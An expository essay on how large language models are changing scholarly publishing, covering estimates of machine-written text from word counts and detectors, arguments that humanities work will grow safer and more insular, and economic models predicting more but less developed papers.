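# How generative AI affects the epistemic and moral quality of scholarly literatures

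## What a scholarly literature is for, and how much of it is now machine-written

A scholarly literature is the body of published work that members of a field read, cite and build on. A chemist who wonders whether a reaction works at low temperature looks there first, and so does a historian who wonders whether anyone has already worked through a particular archive. No one can check a whole field personally, so researchers learn most of what they know about their subject from other people's papers, which they take largely on trust. Universities and funders also judge researchers by what they have published.

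Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing share of academic text has come from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. This could change how reliable and varied a literature is, and whether authors still mean, and take responsibility for, what appears under their names. LLM use is hard to measure, and serious estimates for biomedical papers published in 2025 run from 12% to 77%, depending on what one counts.

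### The path of a paper

Many physicists post a finished manuscript as a preprint, a public version that no referee has yet assessed, before submitting it to a journal. They usually use arXiv, a server that, according to CERN Courier (2026), has long been the main route by which papers in physics, mathematics and computer science circulate before peer review. Preprints are rarer in much of the humanities, where manuscripts generally go straight to a journal.

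An editor reads the paper first and may reject it without consulting anyone else, which is called a desk rejection. Otherwise the editor sends it to referees, usually two or three unpaid researchers from the same area, whose assessment is called peer review. Referees seldom recommend accepting a first version. A favorable decision is usually an invitation to revise and resubmit, which means the author answers each criticism, changes the manuscript and sends it back, sometimes more than once. If the paper is accepted, the journal publishes it months or years after the first submission. Other researchers then cite it, and some of their own results depend on it. If somebody later finds fraud or a fatal error, the journal can retract the paper by publishing a notice that readers should no longer rely on it, but this doesn't change the papers that cited it.

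Referees mostly judge the manuscript itself. They rarely rerun the experiment or visit the archive, so scholarly publishing relies on the author's honesty and on attentive readers after publication.

### Epistemic and moral quality

The epistemic quality of a literature is how well it serves knowledge. It depends on reliability, on diversity, and on how thoroughly authors have worked out their papers. A literature can have one of these qualities and lack another. For example, a field could publish nothing false and still spend a decade on small variations of one question.

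A literature's moral quality is the extent to which it is honest about its origins, has authors who answer for it, and is morally serious. Moral seriousness means treating a question as important and standing behind what one says about it. A paper on euthanasia could be accurate, original and well argued but still lack moral seriousness if nobody stands behind its argument.

These are working definitions of epistemic and moral quality. Epistemic quality can be partly measured, for example by counting retractions or checking whether cited works exist. Moral quality has no accepted measure. We can count the papers that include a statement about AI use, but a careless author may sign the same statement as an honest one, and no scale measures whether an author means it. The evidence on moral quality is therefore mostly argument, with a few rough proxies.

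### Polishing, drafting and generating

Authors use LLMs in different ways. In polishing, the author writes the text and the LLM corrects the grammar, smooths the phrasing or translates. In drafting, the author supplies findings, notes or an outline and the LLM turns them into paragraphs. In generating, the LLM also supplies the content, working from little more than a topic or a dataset. Polished text is AI-assisted. Text is machine-written if its wording comes mostly from an LLM, even if every claim came from a scholar's detailed outline.

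*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) describes a consensus in publishing that an LLM cannot be an author but may help with readability. Surveys suggest that researchers use LLMs more often to polish text than to draft it, or did when they last gave detailed answers. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) collected ten such surveys. In one, from 2024, 28% of 5,229 researchers had used an LLM to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft.

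Wording and content are harder to separate than the norms assume. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, had three LLMs paraphrase human-written peer reviews, then had one of the three, GPT-4o, check each new sentence against the original. Depending on the paraphrasing model, 5.5% to 8.8% of the sentences made a point that the human reviewer had not made. GPT-4o may have misjudged some sentences, but an author who asks only for a polish should probably still check the result for new claims.

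### Estimates from word counts

One way to estimate how much text is machine-written ignores individual papers and counts words across very many of them. LLMs favour certain words. Suppose a marker word appears in 1% of the abstracts that people write and in 5% of those that LLMs write, and that 2% of all abstracts now contain it. If *s* is the machine-written share, then

2% = (1 − *s*) × 1% + *s* × 5%, so *s* = (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 1/4.

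A quarter of the abstracts are machine-written. As a check, in 1,000 abstracts, the 750 human-written ones contain the word a total of 7.5 times on average and the 250 machine-written ones contain it 12.5 times, which makes 20.

The estimate is very sensitive to the rates at which LLMs and people are assumed to use the word. If LLMs actually use it in 3% of their abstracts, the same observation implies a share of one half. If instead people have picked up the word and now use it in 1.5% of theirs, the implied share is one in seven.

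Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, obtained the LLM rate from scientific text they had an LLM produce, and the human rate from papers written before ChatGPT. On mixtures of known composition, the method erred by less than 3.5 percentage points. They then applied it to 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They estimated that by the end of that period, LLMs had substantially changed up to 22% of sentences in computer science and up to 9% in mathematics and the Nature portfolio of journals, not counting spelling and grammar corrections. The method also returned 2% to 3% for November 2022, before people had ChatGPT, so estimates that small are weak evidence of LLM use.

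That was an early estimate, and the method has a known weakness. Researchers generate the LLM samples from their own prompts, and nobody knows how well these samples represent the text that thousands of authors get from theirs. Two studies of this kind estimated 35% and 18% for computer science abstracts from early 2024, a gap that Holzwarth and colleagues attribute to the choice of prompts and models. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided the problem by using no LLM samples. They searched published abstracts for words whose use had jumped well above its earlier level, and found 379 such style words in 2024.

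Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom worked on that earlier study, used the list to estimate the share. Without samples the LLM rate is unknown, but it cannot exceed 100%, so putting 100% into the formula gives a minimum for the share. This minimum is useless for a rare word. In the example above it is about 1%, when the true share is 25%. Common words give a more useful minimum. The word *these* appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend, so the share was at least (50 − 33) / (100 − 33), or 25%. The last step is to pool enough marker words that nearly every LLM-assisted paper contains at least one of them. The LLM rate for the pool is then close to the assumed 100%, which brings the minimum close to the true share.

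Applied to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, the method estimates that the share with any trace of LLM use was 19% for 2023, 52% for 2024, 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025 alone. A single polished paragraph may be enough for a paper to count. In extracts of equal length from December 2025, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The share also varied by country. For 2025 as a whole, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the rest, which is consistent with a good deal of polishing and translation.

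The estimate's weak point is its human baseline. Holzwarth and colleagues extend the 2018–2022 trend in a straight line for three more years and assume that people's own vocabulary followed it. People may have started to copy LLM style, which would inflate the estimate, or to avoid it, which would deflate it. A simulation recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but it took the human rate as known, so it did not test this assumption. Surveys offer some support for a high share. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents used LLMs for writing assistance. The conclusion that most biomedical papers involved LLM use looks safe, but the exact figure of 89% does not.

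Marker words also become less reliable over time. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 words through 2.5 million papers and found 796 that surged after 2022 and 71 that rose and then dropped. *Delve*, the most notorious, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, as developers updated their models and authors learned to delete it. Anyone still counting *delve* would wrongly conclude that LLM use is declining. The signal was strongest in computer science and almost absent in mathematics, but mathematical writing has little room for such words, and a mathematician could rely heavily on an LLM for a proof without using any of them. These corpora include almost no humanities journals.

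### Estimates from detectors

The other approach scores individual documents with an AI-text detector, software that estimates from wording alone how much of a text an LLM wrote. Several studies of scholarly writing use Pangram, a commercial detector trained on human and AI text. It splits a long document into passages of a few hundred words and gives each a score between 0 and 1.

Pangram's published error rates are very low. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 3.3* that version 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.02% of 62,971 human academic texts in English and 0.01% of 65,053 biomedical papers, and missed practically none of 48,443 AI-written academic texts. They work for the company, but outside tests also found very low error rates on human text. Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages that the research group Epoch AI tested in 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web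 content* (2026) reports that a later version flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period before LLM text was common.

Missed AI text is a bigger problem than those figures suggest. When Epoch AI gave LLMs five passages by a particular scientist and asked for a new one in the same style, Pangram missed 25% of the results, and nearly half of those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It misses even more when software is used to disguise AI text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) put LLM-written versions of 642 published abstracts through one such "humanizer", and Pangram then missed more than 96% of them.

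The same experiment showed how poorly a flag separates one use of an LLM from another. Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Once an LLM had reworked their prose, it flagged 64% of them, and 80% of reworked abstracts from 2023 to 2025. The authors' claims had not changed, or at least nobody had asked the LLM to change them. (The prompt asked for a rewrite, so this was heavier polishing than a grammar check.)

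Pangram itself acknowledges that reference lists, bullet points and dense equations are more prone to false alarms, and that PDF files can introduce errors. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that the documentation for version 4.1 also puts AI translations out of scope, which is a problem for a literature in which many authors translate their drafts. The choice of cut-off matters too. On admissions essays from before ChatGPT, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports far more false positives when Pangram's "mixed" verdicts are counted as AI use.

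Richard She's *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (2026) found that 12.4% of a set of biomedical papers from 2025 contained at least one passage that the detector Pangram classed as AI-written. The figure appears in Nature's 2026 feature on how much of the scientific literature AI generates, as Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) recounts. The study screened full papers from 13 journals, excluding the methods sections. False positives cannot explain much of the result. One flagged passage is enough for a paper to count, so errors add up, but at a false-positive rate of 0.02% per passage, a human-written paper of twenty passages would be wrongly flagged only about once in 250 cases. None of 1,000 papers from 2021 was flagged. Only 6 of 5,077 papers looked AI-generated as a whole.

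The estimates of 12.4% and 77% for the same field and year conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things in different samples of journals. Holzwarth and colleagues count any trace of an LLM (77%), while Richard She counts passages that still read as machine-written after the author has finished editing (12.4%). An LLM draft that its author edits heavily can keep a few marker words and still pass the detector. Richard She's sample includes *Cell*, *Science* and *Nature*, which had very few flagged passages, whereas the largest single source of papers in the Holzwarth corpus is *Scientific Reports*. The 77% figure is the better guide to AI-assisted text, and the 12.4% figure to machine-written passages. Both estimates stop at the end of 2025, and because a paper often takes a year or more to appear, they reflect even earlier writing habits.

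Evidence on the humanities is limited. Among unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry, 10% in computer science, 24% in political science and 27% in theology. Abstracts with long academic words tend to score higher, so theologians' writing style could explain part of the gap. But they presumably wrote that way in 2013 too, when Pangram flagged none of their abstracts. The theology figure rests on 21 flagged abstracts out of 79, a sample large enough to cast doubt on the idea that the humanities have avoided machine-written text but too small to show how common it is there.

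Counting submissions does not require an AI detector. arXiv received 2,980,812 submissions between August 1991 and March 12, 2026, according to its page *Monthly Submissions* (2026). That total does not show whether submissions have risen recently. For a single journal, *Organization Science*, *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. These counts do not show who or what wrote the extra papers, though CERN Courier links arXiv's stricter content policy of July 2026 to a rise in AI-generated submissions.

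### Who did the thinking

A detector that works from wording will flag a paper whose author spent two years on the problem, wrote a detailed outline of the findings and had an LLM turn it into prose. It will clear a paper whose author asked an LLM for a thesis and the arguments for it, then wrote the prose themselves.

Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this result in *IdeaLens*. Pangram flagged 92% of the documents that LLMs had written from full human outlines, and 8% of 50 short stories that people had written from an LLM's outline. Gartenberg and colleagues note that Pangram also cannot detect AI use in background research or coding.

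The detector IdeaLens tries to do better by reducing a document to an outline of what the author decided to say, stripped of most of the original wording, and judging the outline. Its flag rate on LLM-written documents fell from 95% to 7% as the human plan behind them grew more detailed, and it flagged 68% of the 50 stories. General-purpose models can now attempt the same task from a plain prompt. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-made in 98% of such human-written stories, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so in 30%.

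This is progress, and one can no longer say that software detects only wording. But 50 stories by 17 computer scientists are weak evidence of how well it would judge a monograph or a clinical trial. Results closer to scholarship are less encouraging. When Zou and colleagues trained models to tell whether the point in a peer-review sentence came from a person or an LLM, the models scored about 90% on a standard accuracy measure. The score fell to about 60% after an LLM had rewritten the sentences to remove cues of style, which means that much of the models' earlier success had come from recognising style.

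Even a perfect detector of machine-generated ideas would show only where a paper's claims came from. A biologist may take a hypothesis from an LLM, spend a year trying to refute it, and end up understanding it better than anyone. Another may start from an original idea and never check the argument that the LLM built around it. The finished text reveals little about what the author checked, which alternatives they discarded, or how ready they are to defend the result. Learning this requires looking at how the author worked, which is why Karr and colleagues want institutions to consult drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation before acting on a detector's score.

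## The view that scholarship will become safer, more technical and more insular

In *AI-produced humanities research* (2026), Thomas Metcalf, a philosopher at the University of Bonn, considers what happens to a literature once LLMs generate many or most of its manuscripts. He predicts that "safe, technical, and insular" papers will dominate the humanities even more than they do now, and that their growing number will leave less journal space and attention for radically innovative work. If he is right, the literature could get worse even if every machine-written paper is accurate, well argued and checked by its author.

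Metcalf calls this outcome likely, and claims it only for the humanities. He traces it to the present incentives in humanities publishing and to what LLMs will be able to do in the near future. (He also suggests a few ways to limit the damage.)

### How competent papers could make a literature worse

Metcalf's title calls the danger "technical incrementalism". In an imaginary debate in ethics over whether a promise made under threat is binding, one philosopher has proposed three conditions for a binding promise, another has published a counterexample, and a third now writes a paper adding a fourth condition to deal with it. On a natural reading of Metcalf's terms, the third philosopher's paper is safe because it challenges no one's assumptions, so referees who work on the topic will find little to object to. It is technical because its merit lies in its fine distinctions. It is insular because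 its problem comes from earlier papers in the debate and its solution interests few people outside it. These features need not occur together. An edition of a medieval manuscript is highly technical, but historians, linguists and theologians may all use it.

Elizabeth Anscombe's 1958 essay "Modern Moral Philosophy" is close to the opposite of safe, technical and insular scholarship. Anscombe argued that philosophers should give up the concept of moral obligation if they could, because it made sense only alongside belief in a divine lawgiver. She added that the differences between the well-known English moral philosophers since Henry Sidgwick were of little importance. A careful referee could have found plenty to object to, but the essay helped revive the study of virtue, and philosophers still argue about it.

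The fourth condition may be correct, and the paper may deserve publication, but it is a problem if nearly everyone writes papers like it. If the debate rests on a mistaken idea of what a promise is, the refinements will all repeat the mistake, and the scholars writing them have little reason to look for it. A false assumption in chemistry will probably cause an experiment to fail eventually, but one in philosophy or literary criticism may survive until another scholar attacks it. This would be one reason to worry more about the humanities than the sciences, though Metcalf may have others.

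Some philosophers would go further and deny that technical skill matters most. A post on the blog Leiter Reports (2026) argues that philosophy is closer to literature than to a hard science, and that subjects such as beauty and obligation presuppose human feelings and perceptions that LLMs lack. Metcalf's prediction would hold even if LLMs understood obligation perfectly well, as long as people mostly used them to write fourth conditions.

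### The steps of the argument

Metcalf's abstract gives the two causes and the result. A reconstruction of how one leads to the other takes four premises:

1. Hiring and promotion committees reward scholars for the number of papers they place in good journals.
2. Referees at those journals favour careful, narrow additions to existing debates.
3. LLMs are good at producing such papers, or soon will be.
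4. Journal places and readers' attention grow more slowly than submissions.

Scholars will therefore submit many more safe papers, and radical papers will lose places and readers to them.

To illustrate the last step, suppose a field has 100 journal places a year and receives 90 safe papers and 10 radical ones, so all of them appear. LLMs then double the number of safe papers to 180, so 190 papers compete for the 100 places. If all have equal odds, each has a 53% chance of acceptance. About 5 radical papers appear instead of 10, although nobody has become more hostile to radical work.

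If *s* safe and *r* radical papers compete on equal terms for *N* places, the expected number of radical papers published is *N* × *r* / (*s* + *r*). The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Scenario | Safe papers submitted | Radical papers submitted | Places | Radical papers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before LLMs | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Safe submissions double | 180 | 10 | 100 | 5.3 |
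| The same, but a radical paper has half a safe paper's odds | 180 | 10 | 100 | 2.7 |
| The same as the second row, but radical submissions also double | 180 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| The same as the second row, but journals print everything | 180 | 10 | 190 | 10 |

The example starts with every paper being accepted, which is unrealistic but doesn't affect the conclusion. With ten times as many submissions and only 50 places, doubling the number of safe papers would still cut the number of radical papers published from 5 to 2.6. The assumption that every paper has the same chance of acceptance matters much more. If editors could recognise the ten good radical papers and wanted to publish them, all ten would appear however many safe papers were submitted. The example also assumes that LLMs multiply the number of safe papers but don't change the number of radical ones, which is the assumption most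 open to doubt.

Doubling is realistic for at least some fields. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026) reports that journal editors at recent conferences in applied linguistics and writing studies said their submissions had doubled or tripled within a year. Tripling would leave 3.6 radical papers in the example. But this evidence is anecdotal, and a rise in submissions doesn't show how many of the extra papers were safe.

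### Were the journals already conservative?

Metcalf's phrase "even more dominated" implies that they already were, and other scholars have made similar complaints. Eric Schliesser, who works in philosophy and political theory, objects to the extremely low acceptance rates of the leading philosophy journals in *When Mind and Phil Review are publishing papers by Claude 7.3*, a February 2026 post on the blog Digressions Impressions. He thinks these rates slow the advance of knowledge and let a few gatekeepers, usually senior scholars with a reputation as a "safe pair of hands", decide what counts as great scholarship. In literary studies, an essay in boundary 2 argues that criticism was already becoming formulaic and that AI is speeding this up.

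These are the opinions of insiders, and Schliesser's point about gatekeepers does not establish the second premise, because a cautious editor might still publish a daring paper. A proper test would compare the outcomes of bold and cautious submissions of similar quality, which requires access to the rejected papers. Journals have released little information even on simpler matters. According to *Symbolic scarcity and epistemic waste*, evidence on whether AI has changed rates of desk rejection or acceptance remains limited.

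If the journals were already very conservative, that supports Metcalf's second premise but makes LLMs less important. A field that published only two radical papers a year would lose about one of them if safe submissions doubled, and most of the damage would predate ChatGPT. Much of the boldest work in the humanities has appeared in books, which compete for readers but not for space in journals.

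The first premise is easier to accept. Lisa Herzog's *The text is not the product* (2026) describes a culture in which productivity is a supreme norm and "prolific" is a term of praise. One paper in a top journal may help a career more than five elsewhere, but when a journal rejects nearly everything, an author who can submit more papers has more chances of getting one accepted. A committee that cares only about prestige therefore also rewards volume.

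### What LLMs are good at

Yascha Mounk, a political scientist, argued in a February 2026 essay that LLMs could write convincing humanities papers with relatively little guidance, and offered one written with Anthropic's Claude as proof. The paper was about how AI companies shape the conditions in which people form beliefs. In the comments on his site, one reader complained that the paper combined two familiar ideas, that corporations resemble states and that they influence what people know, under a new term that disguised this. Another reader asked what would count as original if this didn't. A third thought Mounk was underrating his own part, because he had chosen the topic from five suggestions and steered the model to John Stuart Mill's letters. If the first reader is right, the paper is a good example of what Metcalf fears, though the third reader's view would mean that an expert still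 decides how adventurous such a paper is.

Other signs suggest that LLM-written papers stay close to familiar ideas. A commenter on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) said that about half of the AI-written papers seemed to make the same claim about what it takes to be a testifier or a knower. This is one person's impression, and referees may notice AI authorship mainly when a paper is formulaic. *Context‐Stratified Mendelian Randomization*, a statistics paper, cites recent work suggesting that AI systems prefer ideas close to existing knowledge and challenge assumptions less often than human researchers do. It suggests that one cause is training on published research, which leaves out the failed ideas and rejected grant proposals that human scientists learn from.

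Insularity may have a simpler cause, which is that scholars increasingly write from what an LLM can supply. In *Perils of the New Armchair Scholarship*, the historian Dan Cohen (2026) compares academics who lean too heavily on AI to nineteenth-century scholars who wrote about the world without deeply engaging with it. An LLM can draw on a vast amount of digitised text, but not on a box of letters that nobody has scanned. Papers written this way will tend to be about other papers.

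LLMs may still be capable of radical work. They have already produced new results in mathematics and physics. But a surprising thesis about justice can't be checked the way a mathematical proof can, so someone who got a hundred such theses from an LLM would have to work out which were worth defending. Brian Earp, who edits the journal *JME Practical Bioethics*, treats the matter as open. On Daily Nous, he announced a special issue on questions that include whether a well-prompted AI could produce a meaningful advance in ethics. Metcalf's third premise is plausible for typical use today, but it could become false within a few years.

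### Space and attention

Most journals now publish online, where hosting one more paper costs little, and a philosopher whom every journal has rejected can post the paper on a public server. The leading philosophy journals have room for more papers but still reject most of them. As Schliesser explains, their low acceptance rates produce prestige, which universities use in hiring and promotion. A journal that published everything would lose the prestige that made people want to publish there.

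The publication slots that matter for careers will probably stay roughly fixed while submissions grow. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), a simulation study of AI's effects on academic publishing, relays a warning about this kind of "capacity crisis", in which acceptance rates plummet because of demand rather than higher standards. Referees' time is limited too. *Symbolic scarcity and epistemic waste* argues that LLM manuscripts that contribute little are now fluent enough to get past an editor's first look, which leaves the sorting to expert referees. An unfamiliar argument often takes longer to judge than a familiar one, and an overworked referee may give up on it sooner.

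Even if journals printed everything, the ten radical papers would be 10 out of 190, as the table's last row shows. Someone who reads 20 papers a year at random would then find about one radical paper, instead of two as before. Limits on readers' attention would therefore cause nearly the same loss as limits on journal space, and they are much harder to remove.

Scholars choose what to read by following recommendations, citations and names they know. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, proposes also filtering by authorship. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), he argues that expert human authorship is itself evidence that a view deserves thought. Filters like these would protect some radical work, but unevenly. A famous professor's strange paper will find readers however many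 papers are published, but a graduate student's has little to distinguish it from the other 189, and a reader can't easily confirm that a person wrote it.

### Whether risky work gets cheaper too

LLMs may help people attempt bold projects as well as safe ones. Res Obscura's *AI makes the humanities more important, but also a lot weirder*, written by a historian, notes that humanities scholars without technical training can now write their own code. It predicts that the next generation of historians will take custom research tools for granted. A historian with an odd hunch about a century of merchants' letters could test it in a week, without first finding a grant and a programmer.

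Whether this offsets Metcalf's effect depends on which kind of work LLMs speed up more. Suppose a safe paper takes four months and has a 20% chance of acceptance, and a radical one takes a year and has a 10% chance. A year of safe work yields 0.6 acceptances on average and a year of radical work 0.1, a ratio of six to one. If an LLM cuts the safe paper to one month, the ratio rises to 24 to one. If it also cuts the radical paper to three months, the ratio returns to six to one.

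For now, LLMs probably save more time on safe papers, because writing up is a larger share of the work. Finding a new way to think about a subject takes reading, false starts and time, and the main risk is that referees will then reject the result. An LLM can raise likely objections in advance but cannot make the referees more open-minded. On the other hand, a scholar who needs six papers for tenure and can now write them in half the time has years left for something ambitious. That would help until tenure committees responded to the higher output by requiring more papers.

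Safe papers could also lose their value, because a committee learns little about a candidate from a paper that anyone could produce in an afternoon. One commenter on Mounk's essay hoped that human papers would improve, since mediocre ones would no longer be worth publishing. Laurent Dubreuil's book, *Humanities in the Time of AI*, treats AI's competence at summaries and consensus positions as a chance for the humanities to turn to creation, and the essay in boundary 2 urges critics to write outside the established academic formats. These are hopes and exhortations, but they identify a real gap in the argument. Metcalf reasons from current incentives, which LLMs may change.

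### Schliesser's alternative

Schliesser's post is largely about this possibility. He wrote it in reply to Mounk, about two months before Metcalf's paper appeared. The AI-written articles in *Mind* and *The Philosophical Review* that its title mentions are imaginary. He shares Metcalf's low opinion of the present incentives. Metcalf expects LLMs to make the effects of those incentives worse, but Schliesser hopes that LLMs will break the system that creates the incentives. Once a publication no longer proves that its author is talented, universities would have to find another basis for prestige, and journals could concentrate on circulating knowledge.

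He suspects that some humanities fields are already giving more credit to work that LLMs are unlikely to do soon, such as studies of objects with no existing secondary literature, or writing in an idiosyncratic form. This is roughly the opposite of technical incrementalism. He would be sad if scholars could no longer win recognition from their peers because nobody felt sure whose work it was. Still, he thinks the growth of knowledge may well outweigh that loss, and he imagines reading a future model's monographs with disinterested pleasure.

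That last hope assumes that the monographs will contain new knowledge, which Metcalf gives reasons to doubt. Even a literature free of career incentives could also contain more papers than anyone can read. And Schliesser himself gives a reason to think that journals will keep their role, because universities that run on prestige need something scarce to award it for, and he doubts that teaching or mentoring would serve. He expects publishers to try certifying their journals as free of LLM text, though he thinks they will probably fail, and he concedes that the top universities may revere journal publication for a while longer. If they do, the incentives behind Metcalf's prediction will remain while LLMs make safe papers easier to write.

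## The view that cheaper writing produces more papers, each less developed

Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) argue in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* that LLMs will tend to make researchers publish more papers and develop each one less. A month of work now produces more, which makes researchers' time more valuable, so they move on from each paper sooner. This worry applies to bold papers as much as to safe ones, whereas Metcalf's was about which kinds of paper would multiply. They think the many academics who hope LLMs will take over their chores and leave them more time to think are probably mistaken.

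Duede and colleagues assume that LLMs work as well as their most enthusiastic supporters imagine, saving time at almost no cost and adding no errors. The argument therefore doesn't depend on LLMs being unreliable, and if the argument is right, better LLMs won't remove the problem.

### Discovery, required work and optional development

The model comes from ecology, where it describes how animals forage. A bird eats the easiest berries in a bush first. It does best to leave before the bush is empty, once berries come more slowly than the average rate it could get by flying from bush to bush.

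In the model, a research project starts with a discovery phase of length *s*, in which the researcher might form a hypothesis and run a first experiment. The researcher then learns *v*, the most that the project could be worth, and either drops the project or develops it. Development starts with required work, *a*, such as making figures, formatting and submitting. The researcher can then add optional development, *b*, such as follow-up experiments or extra statistical checks. The paper realises a share *u* of *v*. This share is zero until the required work is complete, then rises with *b*, quickly at first and more slowly later.

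The researcher decides which projects to develop, and how far, so as to maximise value per unit of time:

E[*v* × *u*] / (*s* + E[*a* + *b*])

E is the average over all the projects the researcher starts. A dropped project adds nothing to either average, but the researcher still spends the discovery time *s* on it.

### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of an hour is the value the researcher could have achieved by spending it on something else. In this model, it equals the value per hour that the researcher achieves in the long run.

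Suppose a historian needs six months to explore a lead and three months to write it up. Half of the leads are worth 10 points and half are worth 3. Publishing everything yields an average of 6.5 points per lead every nine months, or 0.72 a month. Publishing only the good half yields an average of 5 points per lead explored every seven and a half months, or 0.67 a month, so the historian does better by publishing everything.

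An LLM then cuts exploration to two months. Publishing everything now yields 1.30 a month, and publishing only the good half yields 1.43. Writing up a weak lead still yields 3 in three months, or 1 a month, so the historian can do better by looking for another lead. If an LLM also cuts writing to one month, the weak lead yields 3 in that month. Publishing everything then yields 2.17 a month, compared with 2.00 for the good half alone, so the weak leads are worth publishing again.

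The same reasoning tells the researcher when to stop improving a paper, which is when another week on it would add less than a week spent on new projects. Duede and colleagues derive three main results:

- **Shorter discovery** makes researchers choosier about what they publish, because starting again costs less. It also makes them less thorough, because their time is worth more elsewhere.
- **Less required work** makes them less choosy and less thorough. The higher opportunity cost would by itself make them choosier, but for a borderline project the time saved on writing up always outweighs it.
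- **Faster optional development** makes them more thorough. Opportunity cost rises here too, but the amount that an extra hour adds to a paper rises by more. The effect on choosiness could go either way.

They expect researchers to become choosier in some technical fields, where LLMs may help people find the best projects quickly. In disciplines based on fieldwork, where LLMs mostly speed up analysis and writing, they think a larger share of investigations may be published.

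Required work is easier to tell from optional work in a laboratory than in the humanities. Philosophers often find flaws in an argument while trying to write it down. If an LLM writes the draft, they may be spared a chore, but they may also miss the stage at which they would have improved the paper.

### A worked case

To see how large the loss of thoroughness might be, suppose that every project has a value of 1 and that optional development realises 1 − e^(−*b*) of it. Nobody drops a project, since they are all alike, so only the sum *s* + *a* matters. The researcher maximises

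(1 − e^(−*b*)) / (*s* + *a* + *b*),

which is highest when e^*b* = 1 + *s* + *a* + *b*. If *s* + *a* = 2, the best *b* is about 1.51 and each paper realises 78% of its value. If an LLM cuts *s* + *a* to 1, the best *b* falls to 1.15 and each paper realises only 68%. The table adds two cases in which optional development also gets faster.

| What becomes twice as fast | Best *b* | Value realised per paper | Papers per unit of time | Total value per unit of time |
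|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.51 | 78% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Discovery and required work | 1.15 | 68% | 0.47 (+63%) | 0.32 (+43%) |
| Optional development | 0.97 | 86% | 0.34 (+18%) | 0.29 (+30%) |
| Everything | 0.75 | 78% | 0.57 (+100%) | 0.44 (+100%) |

In the second row, each paper is worse but the total value is higher. The researcher in the model maximises total value, so saving time can only raise it, whatever the numbers, and writing less thorough papers is part of the best response to the saving. If reading and reviewing papers took no time or effort, it would be hard to see what was wrong with this.

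The model predicts less thorough work, but the incentive in this example is weak. If the researcher had kept *b* at 1.51 after the speed-up, papers and total value would both have risen by 40%. Being less thorough raises the gain in total value only to 43%. A researcher who takes some pride in finished work, or expects a demanding referee, might well forgo the extra three percentage points.

In the last row, LLMs speed up every stage equally and thoroughness doesn't change, because the researcher does the same things twice as fast. Duede and colleagues conclude that LLMs push researchers to "do more, less well", but that holds only if LLMs save more time on discovery and required work than on optional development.

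### When readers have to pay

Papers do take time to read, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, observes that some apparent savings only move time from writing to reading, or from the author to whoever finds the mistake. Suppose we subtract a fixed amount from the value of each paper in the worked case for the time its referees and readers spend on it. Going from the first row to the second then lowers the net total only if that amount exceeds 0.53, about two thirds of what a paper was originally worth. This seems high for most papers.

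Limited attention is a more serious problem than a fixed cost. If the field can read only as many papers as before, 39% of the new output goes unread, and readers get 12% less value than they used to, because each paper they do read is less developed. (In a real field papers differ, and readers who could find the best ones might still come out ahead.)

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models how readers would divide their limited attention. An author's reputation is the probability that a paper of theirs is correct. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it without checking, or check it and use it only if it is correct. In Kuhle's illustration, using a correct result is worth 1 to the reader and using a wrong one is worth −2. If an author is right 80% of the time, trusting their paper is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average, and checking it is worth 0.8 minus the effort of checking. The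 reader therefore checks the paper if that effort is less than 0.4 and otherwise trusts it. If an author is right 60% of the time, trusting their paper would lose 0.2 on average, so the reader checks it if the effort is less than 0.6 and otherwise ignores it.

When writing takes less effort, authors write more papers, which compete for the same hours of readers' time. Checking a paper then means giving up a better alternative, even if the check itself takes no longer. Readers respond by ignoring authors with the weakest reputations and trusting those with the strongest, without checking either group. Suppose readers start with just enough time to check everything. With Kuhle's illustrative numbers, halving the effort of writing leads them to ignore authors who are right less than 35% of the time and to trust those who are right more than 82% of the time. If the effort falls to a tenth of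 its original level, these thresholds become 61% and 70%. Readers then trust an author who is right 80% of the time without checking, although one in five of that author's papers is wrong.

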